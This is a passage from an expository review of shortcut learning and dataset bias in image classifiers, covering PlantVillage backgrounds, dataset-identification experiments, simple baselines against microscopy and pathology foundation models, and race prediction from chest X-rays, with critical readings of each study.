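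Even that small advantage may not come from the background. Molhi and colleagues located the leaf with fixed colour thresholds, which they note can fail on discoloured leaves. A brown patch of diseased tissue could then end up in the "background" picture. They also point out that the outline of the missing leaf may remain visible.

This does not contradict Noyan's 49.0%. Noyan trained a classifier on backgrounds, which measures how much they can reveal about the labels. Molhi and colleagues trained their network on pictures containing leaves and only tested it on backgrounds. Such a network may have learned little about backgrounds even if they contain a lot of information. It may also do badly because a picture with a hole where the leaf should be is unlike anything it saw in training. (The two studies also used different numbers of classes.)

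Molhi and colleagues' training method limits the conclusion further. They started with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it on ordinary PlantVillage pictures until it reached 99.13%. They then trained it further on equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on random blurred noise. The background was useless in two thirds of these pictures, so this training pushed the network to ignore it. They give the three-way comparison only for the final network. Their result shows that a network can do without the background with little loss in performance, but an ordinarily trained network might still rely on it.

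They summarise the comparison with a "background bias coefficient", the share of the original accuracy that disappears when only the background is left:

(98.97 − 23.58)/98.97 = 0.762.

They take this to mean that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf, but accuracies on separate parts of a picture don't divide the total into shares. The leaf alone gave 96.62% and the background alone 23.58%, which add up to more than 100%. A network that got nothing from the background, and always named the largest class when shown only that, would have a coefficient of only about 0.84.

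These results don't rule out capture bias in the leaf pixels. The leaf-only pictures keep the exposure, colour cast and sharpness of the originals, and the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures. A network that recognised each class by the light on its leaves could also score 96.62%. Photographing the same leaves again in different light would test this directly. Mohanty and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a problem, as their network's accuracy fell from 99% on PlantVillage to 31% on pictures from other online sources. But those pictures differed in many ways, so the drop can't be attributed to lighting or any other single cause.

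### Patches from the corner of a picture

Lior Shamir of Kansas State University and his co-workers have applied similar audits to many image collections since 2008. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes the method and its earlier results. The researcher cuts a seemingly blank square of 20 by 20 pixels from the same corner of every picture, then trains and tests a network on the squares alone. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, the network identified the right person 87.8% of the time from squares that contained no face or hair, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of pictures taken inside the digestive tract, its accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

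In the master's thesis *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024), from the same group, repeated the patch test on six collections and added a second test that put each picture's pixels in random order. The network was VGG16, an older convolutional design.

| Collection | Whole picture | Corner patch | Shuffled pixels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
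| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 59% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Natural Images (seven classes) | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| CT scans of lungs (four classes) | 70% | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (twenty objects on a turntable) | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 5% |
| Yale Faces (fifteen people) | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 (twenty classes) | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 5% |

Classifiers shown only the corner patch did better than guessing in all six collections. Their accuracy was less than twice the guessing rate on Imagenette, Natural Images and the CT scans, although the thesis reports at least twice that rate for every collection. On COIL-20 it was more than five times the guessing rate. The makers of COIL-20 photographed each object on the same turntable in a controlled setting, so differences between sessions are a likely explanation for the high accuracy.

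In pictures gathered from the web, the corner is often not blank. It may show sky above an aeroplane or grass beside a dog, which a network can use as legitimate clues about the scene. The patch score for Imagenette may therefore contain no capture bias. Scores on shuffled pixels are even harder to interpret, because shuffling destroys shapes but keeps every colour, including the object's. Erukude reads these scores as signs of hidden bias, but the 40.5% on Natural Images could just as well be due to flowers and cars tending to have different colours.

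Erukude and colleagues looked for a test that could separate context from capture bias and also work on images without a blank corner. They retrained the network after applying a wavelet transform to the images, which splits each one into coarse structure and fine detail at each location. Accuracy fell on the two collections of everyday photographs, from 59% to 50% on Imagenette and from 85% to 72.8% on Natural Images. It stayed at 100% on COIL-20, went from 70% to 69% on the CT scans and rose from 70% to 80% on Yale Faces. They propose treating steady or rising accuracy after the transform as a warning of capture bias.

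Six collections are too few to support that rule. COIL-20 may be so easy that a network can solve it after almost any transform. Yale Faces has only 165 photographs before augmentation, so a ten-point change is based on few distinct pictures. The patch test is easier to interpret when the images have a truly blank area, and Erukude and colleagues recommend their transforms only for collections without one.

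### Guessing which collection a photograph came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which they mixed pictures from several collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection each one came from. If the collections were all fair samples of the visible world, nobody could do better than guess. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three very large collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

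Liu and He checked that the network wasn't just memorising pictures. They split YFCC at random into three fake collections and trained the network to tell them apart. With few enough training pictures, the network memorised them all, but it scored about 33% on new ones, which is no better than chance. The real collections must therefore differ in some way that carries over to new pictures.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a new classifier on each of many reduced inputs to find out how the datasets differ. The classifiers were all deep networks, so only the inputs were simple.

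| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 82.0% |
| Only its fine detail | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A map of estimated distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

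A classifier given only each photograph's average colour, which is three numbers, was about 15 points more accurate than guessing, mainly because YFCC photographs are much darker than the others. It often confused CC and DataComp, which have similar average colours. One participant in Liu and He's study had also listed "darker" as a sign of YFCC.

Outlines, distances and object types overlap heavily, since an outline of a tree already suggests a tree. Each of them alone recovers most of the advantage over guessing, so the scores can't be read as shares of the network's success. The network that sees the whole photograph might use any mixture of these cues.

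Zeng and colleagues argue that content matters more than technical traces such as compression. One of their reasons is that accuracy only fell to 77.4% when they passed every photograph through an autoencoder, a network that reduces a picture to a compact code and then rebuilds it. Liu and He had made a similar case by training on damaged pictures. Blurring left accuracy at 78.1% or more, and strong random noise left it at 75.1%.

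Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this conclusion because the original size of the pictures differs between collections. Networks need inputs of one size, here 224 by 224 pixels, so smaller pictures are enlarged and larger ones are shrunk. Enlarging a 100 by 100 picture blurs it, while a 640 by 640 picture stays sharp when shrunk, so resized pictures still carry traces of their original size. An autoencoder may well preserve this blur, so the traces could survive the treatment that Zeng and colleagues used to remove them.

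Their most direct test used computer-generated textures that depict nothing. They trained three networks of different designs on the real collections, on which the networks scored 84 to 87%, and then gave each network 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels. The networks assigned 746 to 831 of these to DataComp, the most common source of pictures that size. When the textures measured 640 by 640 pixels, the networks assigned 493 to 571 of them to CC, the most common source at that size. The answers changed with the size, which is evidence that the networks rely on size, not just that size is enough to tell the collections apart. But a texture offers little else to go on, so this test doesn't measure how much weight the same networks give to size when a photograph also has content.

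Two further experiments address that question less directly. In one, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which makes originally small and large pictures look more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68 and 72%. The extra step also removes real detail, which may explain some of the drop.

In the other experiment, they trained networks only on the detail lost in resizing. They resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. A small picture changes little in this process and leaves a nearly blank remainder, while a large one loses fine detail and leaves visible edges. Networks trained on the remainders scored 88 to 89%, slightly better than those trained on the pictures themselves, so original size is a very strong cue. However, the remainders also contain some content,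 because the edges trace the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues reached 73.2% with outlines alone.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content without training on the collections' names. They described each picture by its features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and clustered the pictures into three groups by similarity. Under the best matching of groups to collections, 46.95% of the pictures fell in the group that matched their collection. On CIFAR-10, the same method put 81.80% of the pictures in the group that matched their class, so it can group pictures by content when the groups are distinct. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the trained networks' scores suggest.

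That conclusion goes too far, because the algorithm finds the largest differences among pictures, such as people against landscapes, and these need not match the borders between collections. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features named the right collection 66.91% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from size, since a linear classifier on DINOv2 features also distinguished pictures from artificially sharpened copies of themselves 76.61% of the time. Size is less likely to explain the 63.8% that Zeng and colleagues obtained from captions alone, because a sentence about what a photograph shows rarely reveals how many pixels it had. Content therefore predicts the collection fairly well, but the networks also respond to traces of size, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes on ordinary photographs.

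### Colour and compression in tissue pictures

Medical collections can contain similar traces. NCT-CRC-HE-100K is a benchmark of 100,000 small tiles cut from 86 microscope slides of colorectal tissue, in nine classes such as tumour and muscle. *STARC-9* (Subramanian, Jeyaraj and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tiles contain JPEG compression artefacts. JPEG shrinks image files by dividing a picture into small square blocks and discarding fine variation inside each one, which can leave faint edges between blocks.

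Such block edges are a shortcut only if they differ between classes. If every tile had been compressed in the same way, image quality would be lower but the edges would carry no information about the tissue. To test for a shortcut, one could train a classifier on the strength of the block edges alone, then recompress tiles from one class to match another and check whether a network's predictions change.

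Subramanian and colleagues report that training on NCT-CRC-HE-100K gave 79.59% accuracy on 18,000 tiles from 20 slides at Stanford, while training on a smaller collection of stomach-cancer tissue gave 85.9% on the same tiles. They did not isolate compression, and the patients, laboratories and slide preparation can all differ between these collections, so the lower score is not evidence about compression in particular.

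Colour is harder to audit in tissue than in PlantVillage. The two standard stains turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink, so tissue packed with nuclei has a different average colour from muscle. A high score from a classifier that sees only colour could come from this legitimate difference, from differences in how laboratories stained and scanned the slides, or from both. The border pixels of a leaf photograph are easier to interpret because they contain no leaf.

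### What a reduced-input score leaves open

Language researchers have identified two limits to what reduced inputs can show. A reduced-input score is only a lower bound on the information available, and a high score does not show that a model uses that information. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (Nataraj, Das and colleagues, 2026) states both limits when introducing its audit of medical image models, citing Feng and colleagues (2019) for the first and Srikanth and Rudinger for the second.

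The lower bound follows from what accuracy measures. Let c be the reduced input, such as the eight border pixels, and y the label. The best possible rule picks the most probable label for each value of c, so its accuracy is

A* = Σ max P(c, y),

where the maximum is over the labels y and the sum is over all values of c. A trained classifier can match A* but can't beat it, apart from luck on a finite test set. If it scores 49.0%, then A* is probably at least about 49%. If it scores no better than guessing, A* could still be high, because the classifier may have failed to find a rule that exists.

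In Erukude's scrambling experiments on COIL-20, the network scored 20% when individual pixels were shuffled but only 10% when tiles of 32 by 32 pixels were shuffled. The tiled images must hold at least as much information, because shuffling their pixels further would produce the single-pixel version. The lower score therefore comes from the network or its training.

Cues that are uninformative separately can also identify the class when combined. Suppose photographers took class A on grey paper in sunshine and on black paper under cloud, and took class B the other way round, with equal numbers of each combination. Each paper colour and each type of weather would be split evenly between the classes, so a classifier shown only one of these cues would score 50%, but a network shown both could label every picture correctly. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of gap with sentence pairs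 that they made solvable by adding one word.

The second limit, use, applies to PlantVillage. Noyan predicts that models trained on the collection will do much worse on new data, even if it is collected under similar conditions. The eight-pixel result makes this a reasonable worry, but a network that sees the whole leaf may have learned the symptoms instead, much as Srikanth and Rudinger's language model mostly used the premise.

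Nataraj and colleagues combined a reduced-input score with edits and retraining. They studied models that use a caption to help outline a diseased area in a medical image. For colon images, a program had generated part of each caption from the correct outline. It wrote "small" if the diseased area covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" if it covered at least 8% but less than 30%, and "large" if it covered 30% or more. For chest X-rays, annotators had recorded which lung zones were affected.

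A predictor given only the caption explained 54 to 77% of the variation in the size of the diseased area on six of seven test sets, so the captions revealed much of the answer. When published models were given captions containing only the size word or the lung zones, they kept 84 to 98% of the benefit of having a caption on colon pictures and chest X-rays. Removing just those words lost 52 to 77% of the benefit, while calling a polyp a rock made no difference. A model retrained on captions without the size word or lung zones learned to ignore the captions.

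The caption-only score did not always match the results of the edits. On one small set of colon images, captions predicted the size of the diseased area poorly, yet the models still got most of their benefit from the size word. On breast ultrasound images, captions predicted the size well, but the models also used words that named the diagnosis.

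## Simple features and untrained networks against trained models in microscopy and medicine

Researchers can find out how much a large trained model adds beyond simple cues by giving it and a much simpler method the same test. If the two score similarly, a good result on that test is not evidence that training taught the model anything about cells or disease.

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, made this comparison in microscopy, where many biologists now use foundation models. These are networks that a company or laboratory trains once on a broad collection of pictures and that others reuse for many tasks. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple procedure such as linear regression uses them to perform the task. A baseline only needs to produce the list in some other way.

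### Pixel statistics, random weights and cell positions

The simplest baseline describes a picture by the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of the brightness in each colour channel. These statistics do not depend on how the pixels are arranged. The pictures of cultured cells have five or six channels, each showing different parts of the cell, so the baseline describes each picture with at most 18 numbers.

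Another baseline is an untrained network, which has the same design as a trained one but random weights. It may seem odd that random weights are any use, but they can separate the four-pixel rings from the earlier example (two adjacent bright pixels in class A, two opposite ones in class B), which no weighted sum of the pixels can do. Take a filter with two random weights, a and b, and apply it to each pixel and its neighbour all the way round the ring. Replace negative results with zero, as many networks do, and average the four results. Writing [t] for t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, the averages are

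A: ([a + b] + [a] + [b])/4

B: (2[a] + 2[b])/4.

These are equal if a and b have the same sign and differ if they have opposite signs. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, they are ¼ for A and ½ for B. So about half of all random filters can separate the classes, even though their weights were chosen without using the labels, and a network contains many filters.

An untrained network is less transparent than a template because its answers are hard to trace to particular pixels. It is useful as a reference because nothing in it was learned from images. If it matches a trained network's score, its design and the simple procedure applied to its features are enough to get that score. The smallest one in the study has a single layer of random filters, whose outputs are pooled over the whole image.

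For tissue, Svatko and colleagues added a baseline that uses only cell positions. They located the cell nuclei with an existing segmentation network, drew lines joining each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, and gave the black-and-white drawing to an ordinary image network. The drawing contains no staining, texture or cell shape. They also tried networks that take the coordinates directly as input, and an even simpler baseline that only counts the cells.

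### Retrieving related genes

RxRx3-core is a public collection of pictures of cultured cells in which experimenters disabled one of 736 genes at a time. Genes that work together should produce similar-looking cells when disabled. To test this, Svatko and colleagues combined the features of all pictures for each gene and compared all of the roughly 270,000 gene pairs, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. Their score, recall, is the share of gene pairs already documented in the literature that fall among the 5% most similar pairs, so a random ranking would give 0.05.

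| Features | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 |
| CellProfiler (hand-designed measurements of cells) | 0.17 |
| Untrained vision transformer | 0.19 |
| OpenPhenom (foundation model trained on cell pictures) | 0.20 |

OpenPhenom is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into squares and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Its advantage over the untrained version is smaller than the variation between repeats of the test, which is about 0.02. Vision transformers trained on everyday photographs did no better. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did badly with or without training.

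The averages combine five databases of known gene relationships, and the untrained networks did well on only three of them. A small untrained vision transformer had a recall of 0.29 to 0.34 on CORUM and 0.30 to 0.40 on HuMAP, both of which list proteins that form complexes, and 0.22 to 0.25 on StringDB. On Reactome and SIGNOR, which cover pathways and signalling, it scored 0.04 to 0.06, about the same as guessing. One possible reason is that losing any part of an essential complex kills many cells, which changes the brightness of the whole image. In that case, the pixel statistics would reflect real but crude biology rather than a shortcut.

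Svatko and colleagues also found that trained and untrained vision transformers rank the 270,000 pairs in much the same order, which they interpret as a sign that both use essentially the same information. But the two kinds of model share a design, and a correlation over all pairs mostly reflects the 95% that don't count towards recall. Like error consistency (κ), the correlation measures how much the models agree, not which features they rely on. Svatko and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the use of shortcuts comes primarily from such "prediction alignment". A direct test would equalise the brightness statistics across genes and check whether the trained model's ranking changes.

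Two private models, MAE-L/8 and MAE-G/8, were trained on large private collections of similar pictures and reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other models. The pictures therefore contain more usable information than OpenPhenom extracts, so a limit of the task doesn't explain why OpenPhenom scored nearly the same as a random network. Valence Labs, part of the company Recursion, developed OpenPhenom and both private models and, as the paper discloses, employs one of its authors. The private models' features are public only for this collection, so Svatko and colleagues couldn't check whether the models' advantage carries over to other data.

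Training helped more on JUMP-CP, a collection of pictures from several laboratories that treated cells with chemical compounds. The test used eight compounds, and the task was to find other pictures of cells treated with the same compound. Trained models beat untrained ones overall, but the gap depended on the compound. All models found one compound about equally well, only the trained models reliably found another, and no model did much better than chance on a few. The average over the eight compounds is therefore a poor measure of how much training helped with any one of them.

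A related test used 86 compounds, two for each of 43 known mechanisms of action. It measured how often two samples resembled each other more closely than 95% of random pairs did.

| Features | Same compound | Different compounds, same mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Pixel statistics | 22.3% | 10.5% |
| One untrained layer | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| OpenPhenom | 37.8% | 11.4% |

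Training made it easier to recognise the same compound again, but not to recognise that two compounds work in the same way, which is usually the more interesting question for drug discovery. With only 43 mechanisms, the small differences in the last column mean little.

### Predicting gene activity from tissue

The tissue test uses HEST-1k, which pairs small pictures of stained tissue with measurements of gene activity at the same spots. Svatko and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each model's features to predict the activity of 50 genes, rather than a class label. They scored it by the average correlation between predicted and measured values on patients held out from the fitting. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. They also merged neighbouring spots so that each picture held more cells. The table shows the best result of each kind on four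 cancers from this merged version.

| Features | Kidney (CCRCC) | Prostate (PRAD) | Melanoma (SKCM) | Colon (COAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, untrained network | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Cell count | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cell positions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Whole picture, network trained on everyday photographs | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Whole picture, network trained on tissue | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

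On colon cancer, counting cells does as well as the best network trained on everyday photographs, and on prostate cancer it comes close. Networks trained on tissue do better on both. Their advantage is clearest on kidney cancer, where they reach 0.37, against 0.12 for untrained networks and 0.11 for the cell count. The kidney result is also the best supported, because its data come from 24 patients, while the other three sets have two patients each.

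Choosing the best result of each kind favors kinds with many models, and the bottom row shows the best of 14 tissue models. Merging the spots improves the cell count's score. On the original prostate images, the cell count scored only 0.26, compared with 0.38 for the best tissue model. Across all nine tissue sets in the merged version, the cell count averaged 0.28 and the best tissue model 0.47.

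Cell positions predict only slightly better than the cell count on prostate and colon cancer, so the arrangement of the cells may add almost nothing there. Svatko and colleagues say that separating the effect of arrangement from that of count would require comparing samples with equal counts. Counting cells isn't clearly a shortcut, because tumours often differ from healthy tissue in cell density, and a rule based on density could well work at another hospital. The baseline's strong performance is better evidence that many of the target genes are easy to predict than that the large models rely on shortcuts.

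The results for individual genes also show that a model can make poor use of a cue that is sufficient for prediction. Regression on features from H-Optimus-1, a model trained on more than a million tissue slides, gave correlations above 0.8 for several genes. For some others the correlation was barely positive, although cell positions alone predicted those genes well. The regression evidently failed to recover information that was available in a drawing of the cell positions.

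A deep model can also lose to a baseline because of how researchers apply it. Svatko and colleagues tested H-Optimus-1 on BRACS, a collection of breast tissue images in seven classes, by cutting each region into squares and combining the features of the squares. They used the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the classes and expressed out of 100. With 448-pixel squares, H-Optimus-1 scored 48.2, while simple measurements of the nuclei scored 57.0. With 896-pixel squares, H-Optimus-1 scored 75.7 and the measurements 58.0, though the test sets were not identical because the larger squares excluded the smallest regions. Someone who had tested only the smaller squares might have concluded that the model's features were less useful than the simple measurements.

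### Nine numbers from a CT header

In medical imaging, a cue may lie outside the pixels. George, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective*, studied 622 cone-beam CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the jaws, to predict which standard statements the dentists' reports would contain. As a control, they ignored the image and used nine numbers from the file's header: the number of points, the spacing between points and the physical length along each of the three axes. Only six of these numbers are independent, because the length is the number of points times the spacing.

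They fitted a separate logistic regression for each statement and used AUC to score how well it ranked the scans. Over the 37 statements common enough to test, regressions on the header averaged an AUC of 0.627, and regressions on image brightness statistics averaged 0.542. Using both gave 0.637, so brightness added little to the header.

George and colleagues also trained a deep network with 29 million parameters. It scored 0.486 on an average over 985 statements that gives common ones more weight, so this score isn't comparable with the header's 0.627, which averages 37 statements equally. A linear model that used 122 summary numbers from the scan scored 0.593 on the same weighted measure. The deep network therefore did worse than a simple model and no better than ignoring the scan, which would score 0.5. George and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised the training scans.

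The header did best on statements about what the scan covers, with an AUC of 0.945 for whether the lower jaw was in view and 0.872 for the condyles, the rounded ends of the jaw joint. It did not predict disease. The size of the scanned region determines what fits inside it, so using the header to predict coverage is not a shortcut. The deep network also received the header information as an extra input but failed to learn from it, so it missed an easy cue that it should have used. Auditors usually worry about the opposite problem, a network exploiting an easy cue.

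The centre that made the scan was a more troubling cue. Predicting which of the 60 most common sentences a report would use from the centre alone gave an average AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.663 for the image-based model. Each centre had its own phrasing, and on average 72.2% of a sentence's uses came from a single centre. Centres can also differ in their usual scan size and spacing, so some of the header's AUC of 0.627 may reflect differences in phrasing between centres. This is less likely for sentences that state a plain fact, such as whether the lower jaw is in view.

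### Predicting race from X-rays

Baselines came close to deep networks on some of these tasks and beat them on others. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, report a case where every simple baseline fell far short. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social and political construct, not a biological category. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. A standard network identified Black patients in three large collections of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. When networks were trained on one collection and tested on another, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98.

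They then listed possible explanations and trained classifiers on each one without the image.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |

The right comparison for the breast figures is the network's AUC of 0.81 on mammograms, so the gap is smaller there, but none of the baselines performs nearly as well as its network.

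The researchers also tested the networks while holding a possible explanation roughly constant. Within groups of patients of similar body-mass index, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.99. On X-rays with no recorded disease, it was about 0.94. When they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, it was 0.94 to 0.96, although they note that some bone may have remained visible. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but this result is more consistent with disease as an explanation than the others are.

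Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the information to any one part of the X-ray either. One ninth of the X-ray was usually enough to match the score from the whole. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with both. Shrinking the X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels kept the AUC above 0.95, and even a 4 by 4 version did better than chance. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

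### What a failed baseline leaves open

The study's abstract states that the networks' ability is not due to proxies for race such as body-mass index, but this claim is stronger than the tests support. A classifier trained on body-mass index shows only what that one number can predict, whereas an X-ray shows the width of the chest, the thickness of soft tissue and where the fat lies. Similarly, a label such as "enlarged heart" leaves out how large the heart is. A baseline can fail because the cue was recorded too coarsely, even if the cue is important.

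Weak cues can also add up. Suppose that the cues are independent and that each is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Convert each AUC to a number z, the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. If the best classifier combines the cues, their squares add:

z² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ².

An AUC of 0.61, the better result for disease labels, corresponds to z ≈ 0.28, and an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to z ≈ 1.88, so matching the network would take (1.88/0.28)² ≈ 45 independent cues of that strength. Real cues usually overlap, which raises the number, but an X-ray has thousands of pixels that could contain them. The combined test covered only age, sex, disease and body size, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a larger combination of features could partly explain the network's performance.

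The list of explanations may also be missing the right one. They argued against differences in how hospitals take X-rays, partly because networks trained on pictures from a single machine or a single hospital still worked. That makes it less likely that the networks relied on which machine or hospital took the picture, but staff and software can change the settings from one patient to the next. They also wrote that all the patients in two of their collections were imaged in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". One of the two is MIMIC-CXR, from a single hospital in Boston. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR came from portable machines, so the process was not the same for everyone. If some groups of patients had portable X-rays more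 often than others, a network could use the difference.

Later work supports this suspicion. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that acquisition settings affect how networks recognise race, and that mitigating their influence reduces underdiagnosis in underserved groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, varied the confounding variables in heart ultrasound videos and found that they mediate the prediction of demographics. Neither finding implies that acquisition settings fully explain an AUC of 0.97.

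*RadDiff* (2026) presents a method that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It applies the method to X-rays of White and Asian patients and concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. But finding a difference between two sets of images only identifies a cue that a network might rely on, and doesn't show that it does.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race directly, so they did not test whether a network that diagnoses disease uses race. They suggest that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", but they base this on racial disparities found in earlier studies and say that their own work established no new disparities.

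*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for cues that people can't see. The researchers compare the network being tested with one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and with another trained to predict the attribute itself. They rank image regions by how much each region influences each network's output. If the tested network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than the shared anatomy would explain, they treat this as evidence of a shortcut. They describe the evidence as correlational because two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

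Removing information about race from a diagnostic network does not necessarily make its diagnoses more equal. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports on networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on X-rays from another collection. With ordinary X-rays, the AUC for predicting race from the networks was 0.623. Masking everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.566, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079. Masking also lowered the diagnostic AUC itself from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the X-rays around the lungs removed less information about race, with an AUC of 0.593, yet reduced the difference between groups to 0.068.

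## Experiments with a shortcut planted on purpose

Networks can recognise race in X-rays, but nobody knows which cues they use, so researchers can't easily check what a baseline suggests about those cues. If researchers plant a cue, they know what it is, which pictures contain it and how well it predicts the label. They can then train a simple classifier and a deep network on the altered pictures and see how each responds when the cue disappears or points to the wrong class.

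### Coloured digits and other planted cues

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) is a typical example. It gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own average colour. Each training picture got a random shade close to its digit's colour, and each test picture got a random shade close to a randomly chosen one of the ten colours. Colour therefore nearly determines the digit in training but carries no information about it in the test. A classifier that used only colour would score about 10% on the test, while one that used only shape would do as well as on ordinary digits. Kim and colleagues could weaken the cue by widening the range of shades.

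This design tests reliance directly because researchers change the cue and leave the rest of the picture alone. They can remove the cue or replace it with the cue for another class. In an experiment in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, researchers wrote the word PNEUMONIA in the top-left corner of every abnormal training image. Removing the word was then enough to move abnormal images into the normal group. *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* describes a network trained on tissue pictures with the class number printed on them. The network labelled a tumour as healthy when researchers printed the wrong number on the picture.

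Reversing the cue gives clearer evidence, because a network may do badly on altered pictures just because they look unfamiliar. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture and made the line brighter in the test. A network's accuracy dropped by at least 27%, although the line was unrelated to the class. With two equally common classes, unfamiliarity pushes accuracy towards 50%, while reliance on a reversed cue pushes it towards 0%. With more classes, researchers can count how often the network answers with the class that the cue indicates.

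Planted cues can't show whether a real collection contains something similar, but they do provide known cases for checking methods of detecting shortcuts.

### A small network as a warning sign

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, argue that hard problems in image recognition are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so the success of a very simple model is suspicious. If a small network performs nearly as well as a large one on the same data, they take this as a warning that the large one may have learned a shortcut.

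They tried this on coloured digits and on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They "stylised" the photographs by repainting each one in a texture unique to its class. For the digits, the small network was a trained linear classifier and the large one was a 56-layer ResNet. For Tiny ImageNet, the small network had one convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a fully connected layer. With no nonlinear step between the layers, it was also a linear classifier. The large network was a ten-layer ResNet.

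| Training pictures | Test pictures | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | Ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured digits | Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured digits | Ordinary digits | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary photographs | Ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Stylised photographs | Stylised photographs | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| Stylised photographs | Ordinary photographs | 0.7% | 0.5% |

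On coloured digits, the linear classifier came within 2.9 percentage points of the large network, which correctly signalled that the large network relied on colour. Without the colours, the large network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 38.4%. The change in appearance is unlikely to explain this drop, because the same network trained on ordinary digits scored 96.9% on coloured ones. The linear classifier lost much less accuracy, so its dependence on colour was a poor guide to how much the large network depended on it.

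The stylised photographs are weaker evidence of reliance. Both networks fell to about the guessing rate of 0.5% on ordinary photographs, but when Dagaev and colleagues trained the large network on ordinary photographs, with no planted shortcut, it scored only 2.2% on stylised ones. Stylising evidently changes pictures so much that a network trained on one kind can hardly recognise the other.

### Reweighting the training pictures

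Dagaev and colleagues also used the small network to make the large one less dependent on the shortcut. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which is high for a picture when the network gives its correct label a low probability. Their method changes how much each picture contributes to the loss:

1. Train the small network on the collection.
2. Give each training picture the weight w = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the small network assigns to its correct label.
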